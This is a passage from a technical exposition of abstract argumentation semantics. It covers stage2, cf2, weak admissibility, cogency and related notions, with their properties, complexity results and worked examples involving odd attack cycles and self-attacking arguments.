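The last row shows a drawback of the repair. Ruth's framework has one component and a stable extension, {a, f}, so {a, f} is the only stage2 extension. As under preferred semantics, a sceptical agent believes Robin and Ruth here but would believe nobody if the ring had four members. Under cf2, no argument belongs to every extension in either version, which is the result Baroni and Giacomin wanted.

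A self-attacker can also settle a tie under stage2 if it belongs to the same component as the tied arguments. Suppose we add an attack from c to b in Graph 5, because the liar's argument presupposes that John spoke and b denies it. All three arguments then form one component. The set {b} covers all of them and {a} does not, so stage2 allows only {b}, whereas the agent could choose between a and b before we added the attack.

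### Why the agent must leave out something it has defended

A semantics satisfies *reinstatement* if every extension contains all the arguments it defends. This is the second half of Dung's definition of a complete set, and it expresses the natural idea that an agent who has refuted every objection to an argument should accept it. Dvořák and Gaggl prove that any semantics that accepts an argument from an odd ring must violate reinstatement.

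Suppose an extension contains a1 in a ring a1→a2→…→an→a1, where n is odd and greater than 1. Since a1 attacks a2, the only attacker of a3, the extension defends a3 and by reinstatement must contain it. It then defends a5 in the same way, and so on through the odd numbers until it contains an. But an attacks a1, so the extension is not conflict-free. The members of the ring are interchangeable, so the same argument applies to any of them.

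The proof in the last section followed the attacks backwards to find what a1 needs for its defence. This proof follows them forwards to find what the agent must accept once it has accepted a1. Together they show that an agent that accepts a member of an odd ring holds an argument it cannot defend, and rejects or suspends another whose only attacker it has refuted. No refinement of stage or cf2 can avoid this while still choosing from inside the ring.

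Weaker requirements are still possible. *Weak reinstatement* requires every extension to contain the grounded extension, so that the agent at least accepts whatever follows from unattacked arguments. Another requires an extension to contain every argument that it defends and that does not conflict with it. All naive sets meet this condition because they contain every argument that does not conflict with them.

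The following results come from Dvořák and Gaggl, except for the row on preferred semantics, which comes from Gaggl. They concern finite frameworks.

| Semantics | Reinstatement | Weak reinstatement | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | yes | yes | yes |
| Stable | yes | yes | no |
| Naive sets | no | no | no |
| Stage | no | no | no |
| cf2 | no | yes | yes |
| stage2 | no | yes | yes |

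The unplugged recorder shows both of the weaker failures of stage semantics. First, the grounded extension is {a}, but the stage extension {b} omits a. Second, nothing attacks a, so how the agent may judge it should not depend on the rest of the framework. If we evaluate a by itself, the agent must accept it, but adding b and c makes accepting it optional. Under cf2 and stage2, the agent settles earlier components before looking at later ones, so later arguments cannot influence the earlier ones.

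### What it costs to compute

Checking whether a set is a cf2 extension takes polynomial time. The recursion only deletes arguments and recomputes components, and a program can check that a conflict-free set is naive by trying to add each remaining argument. Checking whether a set is a stage extension is harder because the program must rule out any conflict-free set with a larger range, and there may be exponentially many candidates.

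| Task | cf2 | Preferred | Stage and stage2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set an extension? | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this argument in some extension? | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this argument in every extension? | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a short proof of "yes" is quick to check, and coNP contains those for which a short proof of "no" is quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Repairing the ring of six therefore raises the complexity of both acceptance problems by one level. Deciding whether a non-empty extension exists is easy under cf2, stage and stage2, because one exists exactly when some argument does not attack itself.

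Reasoning under admissibility-based semantics is tractable in frameworks without even cycles, because an agent never has two positions to choose between. Dvořák and Gaggl prove that reasoning under cf2 is NP-complete even in these frameworks, because the agent can choose from inside odd cycles. Their proof encodes a logical formula as a framework and represents each variable z by a ring of three arguments, one for "z is true", one for "z is false" and a third that belongs to neither. Under cf2 the agent chooses truth values by choosing a member of each ring, whereas preferred semantics would offer no choice. Arguments for the formula's clauses attack an argument for the formula itself, and each clause argument is out if the agent has accepted a literal that makes the clause true. Some extension therefore contains the argument for the formula exactly when some choice of truth values makes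 the whole formula true.

### Gabbay's objection

Dov Gabbay accepts that odd cycles need a new treatment but argues in *The Equational Approach to CF2 Semantics* that cf2 lacks an independent justification. Whether a set is conflict-free depends only on which arguments conflict, not on the direction of the attacks. If we ask a judge about a cycle of three arguments and he replies that we may accept any one of them, he has told us only what we could already read off the graph.

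The objection is strongest inside a single component, where cf2 ignores the direction of attacks. Suppose that in Graph 2 Mary denounces Robin as well as John. Argument b now attacks both a and c, including its only attacker, a. The only stable, preferred, stage and stage2 extension is {b}. Under cf2 the agent can still choose any of the three witnesses, because a and b were already in conflict before Mary's additional attack.

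Gabbay credits Caminada with a further problem, about attacks that succeed only jointly. Suppose someone wants three items, a, b and c, but can afford only two. Buying any two rules out the third. Dung's frameworks have no joint attacks, but we can represent them by adding two arguments for each item. The first is that the item has not been bought, and buying the item attacks it. The second is that the other two items have used up the money. This second argument attacks buying the item, and the "not bought" arguments for the other two items each attack it in turn.

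The nine arguments form a single component, and {a, b, c} is a naive set because none of the three purchases attacks another directly. cf2 therefore allows the agent to buy all three items with money for two. The framework has three stable extensions, so these are its only stage2 extensions. The agent buys exactly two items in each, so stage2 does not allow all three purchases.

These cases suggest that stage2 answers much of Gabbay's criticism by taking into account the direction of attacks within a component. For the same reason, it treats Ruth's framework differently when the ring has four members. This gives anyone who wants the length of a cycle never to matter a reason to ignore direction, though Mary's case, if compelling, is a reason to consider it.

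Gabbay himself proposes that the agent choose which arguments to reject. In the simplest version, the agent rejects as few arguments as it needs to break every cycle in the components that are not attacked from outside, works out the consequences, and repeats this with what remains. In a ring of three, rejecting c puts a in and b out, so the agent has the same three options as under cf2. In a ring of six, rejecting any one argument leads to one of the two stable extensions. In another version, which Gabbay and his colleagues drew from Talmudic logic, the agent rejects the argument that appeared last and so completed the cycle. Unlike the semantics in this section, this version gives the agent a reason to prefer one option, but the reason depends on when people put forward their arguments, which the graph does not record.

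### Infinite frameworks

In a finite framework, the recursion in cf2 and stage2 ends because each deletion or division leaves a smaller framework. Baumann and Spanring found an infinite framework in which it never ends. It contains arguments a1, a2, … and b1, b2, …, and b1 is a component by itself. Accepting b1 deletes a1, which leaves b2 as a component by itself. Accepting b2 deletes a2, and so on. The definition never reaches a framework with a single component, so it does not determine whether the set of every b is an extension, although accepting every b is the obvious position.

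Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)*, propose two solutions. The first continues the recursion *transfinitely*, so that after infinitely many deletions the agent divides what remains into components again and carries on. This gives the expected set in Baumann and Spanring's example. The second divides the framework into components only once, though the agent still deletes what its choices in other components attack. They call this solution cf1.5 when it uses naive extensions and stg1.5 when it uses stage extensions.

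cf1.5 differs from cf2 even in finite frameworks. In the ring of four with an outside attacker z, deleting b leaves the chain c→x→a, and an agent that does not divide the chain may accept x. The grounded extension is {z, c, a}, so cf1.5 fails weak reinstatement. stg1.5 gives the right answer in this case, because {c, a} covers the whole chain, but it also fails weak reinstatement in general.

No version satisfies directionality in every infinite framework. Andrews and San Mauro show this with an infinite list of arguments in which each attacks all the earlier ones, the same graph as Yablo's paradox. The list has no extension under any version. If the agent accepts one argument, no accepted argument attacks the next one, so the agent should accept that too, but the two conflict. If the agent accepts nothing, it has no reason to leave any argument out.

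If we add two arguments, x and y, that attack each other, and x also attacks everything on the list, the only extension is {x}. Accepting y would leave the list in place, and the list has no extension. On their own, x and y are evenly matched, but the agent has to accept x because only x removes the paradox. Stable semantics treats Graph 5 the same way, with a self-attacker instead of an infinite list. cf2 avoids this problem in finite frameworks because every component has a naive set, but the problem reappears once some later part of the framework has no extension.

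The results are better if each argument has only finitely many attackers:

| Version | Weak reinstatement | An extension always exists | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfinite cf2 | yes | open | open |
| Transfinite stage2 | yes | no | no |
| cf1.5 | no | yes | yes |
| stg1.5 | no | yes | yes |

None of these versions is known to have all three properties. Transfinite cf2 is the only one that still might.

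### Circular objections as a menu

According to Gaggl, the reason to select arguments from an odd cycle is to treat them as "different choices". Gaggl and Woltran give the example of three agents who disagree in a circle, and say that we would want to choose at least one of them.

This makes sense for some decisions. Suppose the physician from the earlier example has only therapies A, B and C, which the studies rank in a circle, and leaving the patient untreated may be worse than any of them. If she chooses A, she has no answer to the study that favours C, but she would face a similar objection if she chose B or C. She can admit this and still defend her decision, because although C is better than A in one respect, there is an unanswered objection to C as well.

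Choosing from inside the cycle makes less sense for beliefs. In Graph 2 an agent can hold {a, s}. It then believes Robin, rejects Mary's word, and accepts on John's word that John was born in Colchester. It leaves out c, John's statement about Robin, only because c attacks a, which it has already chosen. Both of John's statements had the same critic, Mary, whose word the agent has rejected. Bench-Capon held that c and s must have the same status. Under cf2, the only reason to treat them differently is that s is compatible with a and c is not. The agent has learned nothing to suggest that John is a better witness to his birthplace than to Robin's honesty.

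A sceptical agent avoids these positions because it accepts only what belongs to every extension, so it accepts none of the three witnesses. But it still accepts what the extensions share. In Graph 4 they are {a, e}, {b, e} and {c, e}, so the agent concludes that the thermometer is not broken and that it is thirty degrees outside. It reasons by cases, since the maintenance log is a forgery whichever witness it believes. This reasoning is valid only if the agent should believe one of them. If each witness merely calls the next unreliable, all three may be unreliable, and then the agent has no reason to doubt the log. Baroni and Giacomin consider this verdict an advantage of cf2, because it treats three conflicting attackers like two. However, each case is a position the agent could defend when two arguments are tied, but not when there are three witnesses.

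A self-attacker offers no such option, because no conflict-free set contains it. Under stage, cf2 and stage2 semantics, argument b in Graph 1 is in, and its only attacker is a self-attacker. Argument d in Graph 4 is out under all three, and its attackers are the members of a ring of three. The attackers are self-defeating in both graphs, and preferred semantics leaves both b and d undecided. Dung's original worry concerned only the self-attacker. An agent can share that worry, and want to trust the museum clock despite the notice, without agreeing that it should reject the maintenance log because three people who discredit one another all call the log a forgery.

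## Weak admissibility: ignoring attackers that cannot stand

Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht (2020), in *Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation*, propose a semantics under which an agent trusts both the museum clock and the maintenance log. They keep Dung's requirement of defence, but only against attackers that the agent could take seriously. They write that a self-attacker is like a zombie in that "it is there but can do no harm."

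### The reduct and the recursive definition

The *reduct* of a framework by a set of arguments E is what remains after we remove E and everything E attacks. If an agent accepts E, the reduct contains the arguments whose status is still open. A conflict-free set is admissible in Dung's sense exactly when its reduct contains none of its attackers.

Weak admissibility lets attackers remain in the reduct as long as they cannot stand there. A set E is *weakly admissible* if it meets two conditions:

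- E is conflict-free.
- No attacker of E belongs to a weakly admissible set of the reduct by E.

A *weakly preferred extension* is a weakly admissible set that no larger weakly admissible set contains.

The definition is recursive, but the recursion always ends in a finite framework. The empty set has no attackers, so it is always weakly admissible. The reduct of any other set leaves out that set's arguments, so each step deals with a smaller framework.

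In an infinite framework, the definition of weak admissibility may not settle which arguments are weakly admissible. *Tenability and Weak Semantics* gives the example of Yablo's list, in which each argument attacks all the earlier ones. Accepting an argument removes it and the earlier ones, leaving the later ones, which all attack it. A single argument is therefore weakly admissible exactly when none of the later ones is, and no way of classifying the arguments as weakly admissible or not meets that condition for all of them.

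### Running the definition by hand

In Graph 1, the set E = {b} attacks nothing, so its reduct contains only a. Since a attacks itself, {a} is not conflict-free, and a belongs to no weakly admissible set. The agent can therefore ignore a's attack and accept b.

In a bare ring a→b→c→a, the set E = {a} is not weakly admissible. Since a attacks b, only c is left in the reduct. It has lost its only attacker, so {c} is weakly admissible there, and c attacks a. By symmetry, {b} and {c} also fail in the full ring, so the agent accepts nothing.

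The same happens in every odd ring. The numbers of steps from each accepted argument to the next add up to the length of the ring, so at least one of them is odd. If that number is 1, the set has a conflict. If it is 3 or more, the accepted argument removes the argument it attacks, which leaves a chain of an odd number of arguments whose first member has no attacker. The last member of the chain is then acceptable, and it attacks the next accepted argument.

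Baumann and colleagues' main example is a ring a1→a2→a3→a1 in which a3 also attacks an outside argument. This is Graph 2 relabelled: a3 is Mary's argument b, a2 is Robin's a, a1 is John's c, and the outside argument is s, the argument about John's birthplace. For E = {s}, the reduct is the ring alone. No argument in the ring can stand, so b is not a serious attacker and the agent accepts s.

Suppose we learn that Robin has never met Mary and invented what he said about her. This gives us a new, unattacked argument z, which attacks a. The reduct by {s} now consists of z and the ring, and {z, b} is admissible in it because z attacks b's only attacker, so Mary's argument is serious again. The only weakly preferred extension is {z, b}, so the agent rejects s.

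This example shows that the definition ignores two kinds of attacker that new information affects differently. No new information can make a self-attacker acceptable, but one further argument may make a member of an attack cycle acceptable, and the agent must then reject a claim it had accepted.

### Why the agent accepts d in Graph 4

In Graph 4, the three members of a ring all attack d (the thermometer is broken), and d attacks e (it is thirty degrees outside). No weakly admissible set contains a member of the ring, because accepting one member still leaves its attacker unattacked in the reduct. The reduct by {d} is the bare ring, so {d} is weakly admissible. The reduct by {e} contains the ring and d. {d} is weakly admissible in that reduct and d attacks e, so {e} is not weakly admissible. The only weakly preferred extension is {d}.

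Under cf2 the extensions are {a, e}, {b, e} and {c, e}, so the agent rejects d and accepts e. *Recursion in Abstract Argumentation is Hard* (Dvořák, Ulbricht and Woltran, 2022) explains the disagreement. It proves that an agent can find the weakly preferred extensions with the same component-by-component procedure as under cf2, ignoring undecided attackers from earlier components. The two semantics differ only in what the agent selects inside a component, which is a naive set under cf2 and a weakly preferred extension under weakly preferred semantics. In the ring of Graph 4, a cf2 agent selects one witness, who then defeats d. Under weakly preferred semantics the agent selects no witness, so d has no accepted attacker.

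The agent can safely ignore the leftover attackers because a conflict-free set is weakly preferred exactly when its reduct has no weakly admissible set except the empty one. Once the agent has accepted all it can from a component, none of the arguments left there belongs to a weakly admissible set of the reduct.

Which verdict is better depends on what the ring represents. If the three witnesses may all be unreliable, the agent should accept d. Suppose instead that a physician will prescribe one of three therapies that the studies rank in a circle, and all three cause drowsiness. Let d be the argument that the patient can drive home, and e the argument that somebody must collect him. An agent that follows weakly preferred semantics leaves all three therapies undecided and concludes that the patient can drive, which is right only if she prescribes nothing. An agent that follows cf2 semantics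 considers each therapy as a separate case and concludes that somebody must collect him, which is right because she will prescribe one of the three.

### Deleting self-attackers

Baumann and colleagues prove that deleting every self-attacking argument from a finite framework leaves its weakly admissible sets, and therefore its weakly preferred extensions, unchanged. The proof is by induction on the number of arguments. Let E be a non-empty conflict-free set. Because E contains no self-attackers, deleting them before or after forming the reduct gives the same result. The reduct is smaller than the framework, so by the induction hypothesis, deleting self-attackers from the reduct does not change its weakly admissible sets. Those sets determine which attackers of E are serious, so E is weakly admissible either in both frameworks or in neither.

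The theorem settles several earlier examples. In Graph 5, deleting the liar's argument leaves a tie between Mary's report and the silent recording, and the agent may accept either. Deleting the study that discredits its own method likewise restores the tie between the physician's two rival diagnoses. In the version of the recorder example where the liar's argument forms a ring with the others, deleting that argument leaves only a→b, so the agent accepts that the recorder was unplugged. Under cf2, the agent could also believe the recording.

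Dvořák and colleagues prove a related result for larger groups. If no outside argument attacks a group, and the group on its own has no non-empty weakly admissible set, then deleting the whole group changes nothing. We can therefore delete the ring in Graph 2, which leaves s alone, and the ring in Graph 4, which leaves d→e. A program can delete self-attackers permanently, but it would have to restore the ring in Graph 2 when z is added, because z attacks the ring from outside.

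### Keeping Dung's fundamental lemma

In Dung's theory, an agent that holds an admissible set can add any argument the set defends, and the larger set is still admissible. This *fundamental lemma* lets the agent build a position one argument at a time. Baumann and colleagues prove that it also holds for weakly admissible sets, as long as "defends" keeps its ordinary meaning.

Suppose E is weakly admissible and defends x. Then E attacks every attacker of x, so x has no attackers in the reduct by E. If x attacked E, it would be a serious attacker, contradicting E's weak admissibility. So E and x do not conflict. Now suppose adding x to E created a serious attacker. That attacker would belong to a weakly admissible set of the reduct by E and x. This set could not attack x, whose attackers are all gone, so it would have to attack E. Adding x to this set would then give a weakly admissible set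 of the reduct by E that attacks E, which is impossible.

A weakly preferred extension therefore contains every argument it defends, a property called reinstatement that stage, cf2 and stage2 semantics lack. It also contains the grounded extension. Every preferred extension is part of some weakly preferred one, so an agent that switches from Dung's preferred semantics to the weak version can keep any position it held.

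The lemma allows an agent to add arguments but does not require it to state them. In the chain a→b→c, the set {c} is weakly admissible even though it omits a, the argument that defeats b, because the attacker b cannot stand in the reduct. Dvořák and colleagues call this somewhat counter-intuitive, but the oddity disappears when the agent accepts as much as it can, since {a, c} is the only weakly preferred extension. Bodanza (2025), in *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa*, uses this chain and Graph 2 to show that weak admissibility is more permissive than cogency, a rival rule that compares sets of arguments in pairs.

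### Weak defence

Dung's complete and grounded semantics depend on what a set defends, so their weak versions need a weak notion of defence. The obvious definition is too generous in two ways. Under it, E weakly defends a set X if every attacker of X either is attacked by E or cannot stand in the reduct by E.

If E contains only the Quaker argument in the Nixon diamond, the reduct by E is empty, so no argument can stand in it, including the Quaker argument. Under the proposal, the Quaker argument would then weakly defend the Republican argument, which it attacks. Baumann and colleagues therefore require that an ignored attacker not belong to E.

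The other problem arises when two rings share a member. Suppose Wendy belongs to two rings of witnesses. In one, Adam discredits Beth, Beth discredits Wendy, and Wendy discredits Adam. In the other, Wendy discredits Kim, Kim discredits Leo, and Leo discredits Wendy. With one argument for each witness, the attacks are a→b→w→a and w→k→l→w.

If the agent believes Adam, Beth is out, and the reduct is just the attack cycle of Wendy, Kim and Leo. Wendy's attack on Adam cannot stand there, so {a} is weakly admissible. The same reasoning makes {k} weakly admissible. But if the agent believes both Adam and Kim, both of Wendy's attackers are out, and her attacks on Adam and Kim can no longer be ignored. The set {a, k} is therefore not weakly admissible, although neither member attacks the other.

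No weakly admissible set of the whole framework contains w, so on the simple proposal the empty set would weakly defend {a, k}, even though the agent cannot accept that set. Baumann and colleagues rule this out by requiring that X be part of some weakly admissible set before the agent may ignore any of X's attackers. The empty set weakly defends {a} and {k} separately, but not {a, k}. Weak defence therefore applies to sets and cannot be checked one argument at a time.

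With both conditions, a conflict-free set is weakly admissible exactly when it weakly defends itself. A *weakly complete* extension is a weakly admissible set that does not weakly defend any larger set containing it. A *weakly grounded* extension is a weakly complete extension that contains no smaller weakly complete extension. Dung's grounded extension is always unique, so it gives a cautious agent a single position to adopt. The weak version does not guarantee this, since Wendy's framework has two weakly grounded extensions, {a} and {k}.

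In frameworks without odd cycles, the weakly grounded extension is unique, and Dvořák and colleagues show that it consists of the arguments that belong to every preferred extension. If we replace the ring in Graph 4 with a simple tie, the weakly grounded extension is {e}, while Dung's grounded semantics leaves e undecided.

### Adding a fourth witness

Baumann and colleagues write that their semantics "overcome the issue with self-defeating arguments". The deletion theorem supports this claim for self-attackers, but the claim is harder to accept for longer odd cycles because the verdicts still change with the number of arguments in the cycle.

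Dvořák and colleagues prove that the weakly preferred extensions are the same as the preferred extensions in any framework without odd cycles, so with four witnesses we can take the extensions from the earlier tables. With three witnesses, the weakly preferred extensions are {s} in Graph 2, {p} and {q} in Graph 3, and {d} in Graph 4. The table shows how many extensions contain the argument of interest, first for a cycle of three and then for a cycle of four.

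| Argument | Preferred | cf2 | Weakly preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| s in Graph 2 | none → some | some → some | all → some |
| q in Graph 3 | all → some | some → some | some → some |
| d in Graph 4 | none → none | none → none | all → none |
| e in Graph 4 | none → all | all → all | none → all |

Baroni and Giacomin used Graph 3 as an objection to preferred semantics. The weak version avoids this objection because Lesley's claim q is one of two options whether there are three witnesses or four.

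Under weak admissibility, adding a fourth witness to Graph 2 does change the status of s. With three witnesses, Mary's attack on s can't stand, and the agent accepts outright that John was born in Colchester. When Ann joins the circle, the agent can coherently believe both Mary and Ann, so Mary's attack has to be taken seriously. The agent then accepts s in one extension and rejects it in the other. A sceptical agent therefore stops believing John about his birthplace, although Ann said nothing about it. This is the opposite of what happens under preferred semantics, where adding the fourth witness helps s.

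The change in Graph 4 is larger. A sceptical agent believes that the thermometer is broken when there are three witnesses, but with four, all of whom call the log a forgery, it believes that the thermometer works and that it is thirty degrees outside. The fourth witness also changes the outcome under preferred semantics, but there the agent goes from having no opinion to having one, rather than reversing its belief.

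Bench-Capon can accept that the numbers matter, but not the verdict on s, because he holds that c and s must share a status. Under weakly preferred semantics, c is undecided and s is in. The definition gives a reason for the difference. Argument c attacks a, the only argument against Mary, so accepting c restores the credibility of Mary, who disputes c. Accepting s leaves Robin's attack on her in place. This is a coherent account of the graph but an odd account of John, since the agent takes his word on one subject and suspends judgment on another when Mary disputes both.

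### Whose critics count as serious

In *A Principle-Based Analysis of Weakly Admissible Semantics*, Dauphin, Rienstra and van der Torre tested the new semantics against general principles. One of their examples adds an argument to the framework of the two rings. If Kim also disputes a claim t, so that k attacks t, the weakly preferred extensions become {a, t} and {k}.

An agent that holds {a, t} accepts t without answering Kim because, once it believes Adam, she is left in a bare ring with Wendy and Leo. Yet {k} is also an extension of the same framework, so the agent could have accepted Kim's argument. Baumann and colleagues introduced their idea by asking whether it is enough to answer the attackers that have "the slightest chance of being accepted". Kim's argument has such a chance, but {a, t} does not answer it.

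Dauphin and colleagues call the principle that fails here *semi-qualified admissibility*. Under this principle, an extension must attack any of its attackers that appear in some extension of the same framework. They explain that the definition uses the reduct instead because each reduct is smaller than the last, so the recursion ends. As a result, an agent's own choices partly determine which of its critics it has to answer. For example, believing Adam is enough to dismiss Kim, even though he has said nothing about her.

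The same framework also violates *allowing abstention*, the principle that if an argument is in under one extension and out under another, some extension should leave it undecided. Argument t is in under {a, t} and out under {k}, and there is no third extension. Dung's complete semantics satisfies this principle but his preferred semantics does not, so the failure matters mainly for the weakly complete and weakly grounded versions, which ought to suit a cautious agent.

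Those two versions also fail directionality. Suppose two diagnoses p and q attack each other, and q also attacks c, a member of a ring c→d→e→c. Nothing in the ring attacks p or q. Taken alone, the two diagnoses have three weakly complete extensions, {p}, {q} and the empty set, so the agent may suspend judgement. In the whole framework, the only weakly complete extensions are {p} and {q, d}.

The empty set drops out because it weakly defends {d} but does not contain d. The only attacker of d is c, which belongs to no weakly admissible set, and d belongs to the weakly admissible set {q, d}. But {d} is not itself weakly admissible, because an agent could accept c together with p once d has removed e. The physician therefore has to pick a diagnosis because of three arguments that have no bearing on either diagnosis. Stable semantics has the same fault in Graph 5.

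Dauphin and colleagues left open whether weakly preferred semantics can be computed component by component. Dvořák and colleagues proved that it can. The semantics is also directional, so an agent that accepts as much as it can will not let later arguments influence its choice between p and q.

For the weakly complete and weakly grounded versions, no such method can work if it passes only the labels in, out and undecided from one component to the next. The weakly grounded extension leaves both a self-attacker and a tied argument undecided, but it contains c when the self-attacker attacks c and not when the tied argument does. Both attackers have the same label, so the label can't determine whether c is accepted. A semantics in which tied arguments can block others, as Pollock held, but self-attackers can be ignored needs to pass on more than these three labels.

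### What it costs to compute

Dvořák and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete to check whether a set is weakly admissible or weakly preferred, or whether an argument belongs to some such set or to every weakly preferred one. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, regardless of running time. It includes the whole polynomial hierarchy, and researchers generally believe it is larger. All argumentation semantics whose complexity was previously known stayed within the hierarchy's second level.

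The difficulty comes from nested checks. A set passes if none of its attackers that remain in its reduct belongs to a set that passes there. Checking those sets requires further reducts, and so on. Each step turns "there is a set" into "there is no set". Logical formulas that alternate between "for every value of x" and "there is a value of y" have the same structure, and deciding whether they are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. Dvořák and colleagues translate these formulas into frameworks with one layer of arguments for each variable, so that each reduct removes one quantifier.

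The recursion in cf2 takes much less computation because the test inside each component is simple, whereas for weakly preferred semantics that test is the hard part. If every component has at most k arguments, checking a weakly preferred extension takes time proportional to kᵏ multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the framework. This is practical for a large framework made of small components, but infeasible if the framework is a single large component.

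Deciding whether an argument belongs to some weakly preferred extension is easier in graphs without odd cycles, where it is NP-complete, as it is for preferred semantics. Removing even cycles makes the problem easy for Dung's semantics but not for weakly preferred semantics. Wendy's two rings contain no even cycle but still allow a choice between {a} and {k}. Dvořák and colleagues use a copy of this graph for each variable of a formula, with one option meaning "true" and the other "false", to show that the problem is NP-hard even without even cycles.

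### When assumptions support one another

In *assumption-based argumentation*, an agent chooses which assumptions to hold, and rules determine what follows from them. A set of assumptions attacks an assumption if it implies that assumption's contrary. In the simplest systems, called *flat*, no assumption follows from others, and self-attacking assumptions are as harmless as in Dung's graphs. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Berthold, Blümel and Rapberger, 2025) extends weak admissibility to systems without this restriction. In these non-flat systems, the agent must hold a *closed* set, which contains every assumption that follows from it.

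In the museum example, suppose one assumption is that the caretaker wrote the notice and another is that everything he writes is reliable. Together they imply a third assumption, that the notice is reliable. The notice says that nothing on the board is reliable, so the third assumption attacks itself. An agent that held the first two would also have to hold the third, which no conflict-free set contains. The agent can therefore believe that the caretaker wrote the notice or that everything he writes is reliable, but not both.

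If we deleted the self-attacking assumption, the agent could hold the other two together. The deletion theorem therefore fails, as it should, because the self-attacker now works as a *reductio*, an argument that refutes its premises by deriving something absurd from them. Berthold and colleagues find that it still does no harm to the assumptions it attacks. For example, if the notice also says that the clock is wrong, the agent can still trust the clock.

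This is closer to Pollock's view of the pink elephant than the original theory was. In Graph 1 the agent accepts b, that the elephant looks pink, because the graph does not show that the self-defeating argument starts from b. Once the framework includes that link, an agent cannot accept every step that leads to the self-defeating conclusion, although it may still be able to choose which one to give up.

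One drawback of the extension is that a weakly admissible set may not exist. If a self-attacking assumption can be derived without any assumptions, every closed set must contain it but no conflict-free set can, so not even the empty set is weakly admissible. The fundamental lemma also fails, because adding an assumption that a set defends may require adding a self-attacking one too.

Berthold and colleagues tried to repair this by requiring a set to contain only those implied assumptions that it can also defend. But then the agent can no longer build a position in stages. In their counterexample, d implies c, b attacks c, and a attacks b. The agent may hold d without c, because d does not defend c. It may then add a, which is acceptable in the reduct. But a defends c, so the combined set {a, d} would have to contain c and is therefore not acceptable. The repair thus loses *modularization*,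 the ability to combine a weakly admissible set with a weakly admissible set of its reduct. Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht (2020) introduced this property in *Comparing Weak Admissibility Semantics to their Dung-style Counterparts*. It holds for weak admissibility both in Dung's graphs and in Berthold and colleagues' unrepaired version.

### What the agent is committed to

An agent that follows weakly preferred semantics acts on claims whose only remaining attackers undermine themselves or one another, even though it has not answered those attackers. The visitor relies on the museum clock to catch the train and can explain why the notice does not count against the clock, but has no evidence that the notice is wrong about the clock. Similarly, an incoherent objection in a debate no longer blocks a claim.

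An agent using weakly preferred semantics also takes a risk that one using Dung's preferred semantics avoids. When Robin turns out to have invented his story, the agent using preferred semantics goes from having no opinion about John's birthplace to rejecting the claim. The agent using weakly preferred semantics has already accepted the claim, because it dismissed Mary's objection when the objection was only unresolved. It may also have acted on the claim, perhaps by writing to Colchester for a birth certificate. This cannot happen when the dismissed argument attacks itself. An agent that wants to act on the weaker verdicts therefore has a reason to record whether each argument it dismissed was a self-attacker or part of a longer attack cycle, and to hesitate over irreversible steps in the second case.

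The two semantics also differ in who has to supply missing information. Under preferred semantics, the visitor can't rely on the clock until somebody adds that the notice discredits itself. Under weakly preferred semantics, anyone who thinks that a self-defeating source should still cast doubt on its target has to supply the missing information. For example, unless somebody adds that John the liar is not to be trusted, the agent accepts what John says about his birthplace, even though John has said that everything he says is false.

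## Other rules for discounting self-defeating attackers

Weak admissibility applies the same test to every attacker. The museum notice, which discredits itself, fails this test, and so do the three witnesses, who discredit one another. An agent may therefore ignore them all. Other rules treat these two cases differently, and some also let the agent ignore arguments that are merely tied.

### Cogency

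*Two approaches to the problems of self-attacking arguments and general odd-length cycles* (Bodanza and Tohmé, 2009) defines two semantics, *sustainable* and *tolerant*, based on whether a set of arguments can defend itself relative to the sets that might challenge it. The two capture different intuitions about self-attackers and odd cycles. Both accept at least the arguments that preferred semantics accepts, and under certain conditions they coincide with each other and with some of Dung's semantics.

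In 2016 they and Guillermo Simari developed the idea into a way to compare two sets of arguments. A set X *withstands* a set Y if X is conflict-free and attacks every member of Y that attacks X. X *beats* Y if X withstands Y but Y does not withstand X. A set is *cogent* if no set beats it.

In Graph 1, any set that attacks b must contain a. A set containing a is not conflict-free, so it cannot beat anything. This makes {b} cogent, so the visitor can trust the clock.

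Equivalently, a set is cogent exactly when it is conflict-free and attacks each of its attackers that does not attack itself. If an argument y attacks a set X but not itself, and X does not attack y, then {y} beats X. If X is conflict-free and has no such attacker, it withstands every conflict-free set, so nothing beats it. Deleting all self-attackers and then applying Dung's definition of admissibility gives the same result.

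Bodanza proved in 2025 that every cogent set is weakly admissible. Suppose a cogent set E were not weakly admissible. Since E is conflict-free, some weakly admissible set of the reduct by E would attack E. But E attacks nothing in its reduct, so E could not attack that set back. The set would therefore beat E, contradicting the assumption that E is cogent.

The converse fails in Graph 2. The set {s} is a weakly preferred extension there, but {b} beats it because b attacks s and s attacks nothing. So an agent that follows cogency trusts the clock but does not accept John's word about his birthplace. The agent takes Mary's objection seriously even though no cogent set contains the objection.

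Cogency resolves the problem in Dung's closing example and leaves the rest of his theory unchanged. Since the agent ignores only self-attackers, it never has to give up a belief because an attacker it ignored has become acceptable. Deleting self-attackers is also easy, so reasoning is no harder than under Dung's admissibility. But the number of witnesses still matters in the same ways as under preferred semantics, and the agent has no opinion about the thermometer in Graph 4.

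A looser criterion, *cyclic cogency*, lets the agent keep a set X that another set Y beats, provided that a chain of sets leads from Y back to X, each beating the one before. In Graph 2, {c} beats {a, s}, but {b} beats {c} and {a, s} beats {b}, so {a, s} is cyclically cogent. So are {b} and {c, s}, and these three sets are the extensions that cf2 allows. The set {s} alone does not qualify, because {b} beats it and no chain leads from {b} back to {s}. The agent can therefore believe John about his birthplace only if it also sides with Robin or with John in the quarrel.

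### Undisputed sets

Weak admissibility takes a lot of computation to check because the same test must be repeated on ever smaller reducts. Thimm (2023), in *On Undisputed Sets in Abstract Argumentation*, defines two alternatives that stop after one or two rounds. A conflict-free set is *undisputed* if its reduct has no non-empty set that is admissible in Dung's sense. It is *strongly undisputed* if its reduct has no non-empty undisputed set.

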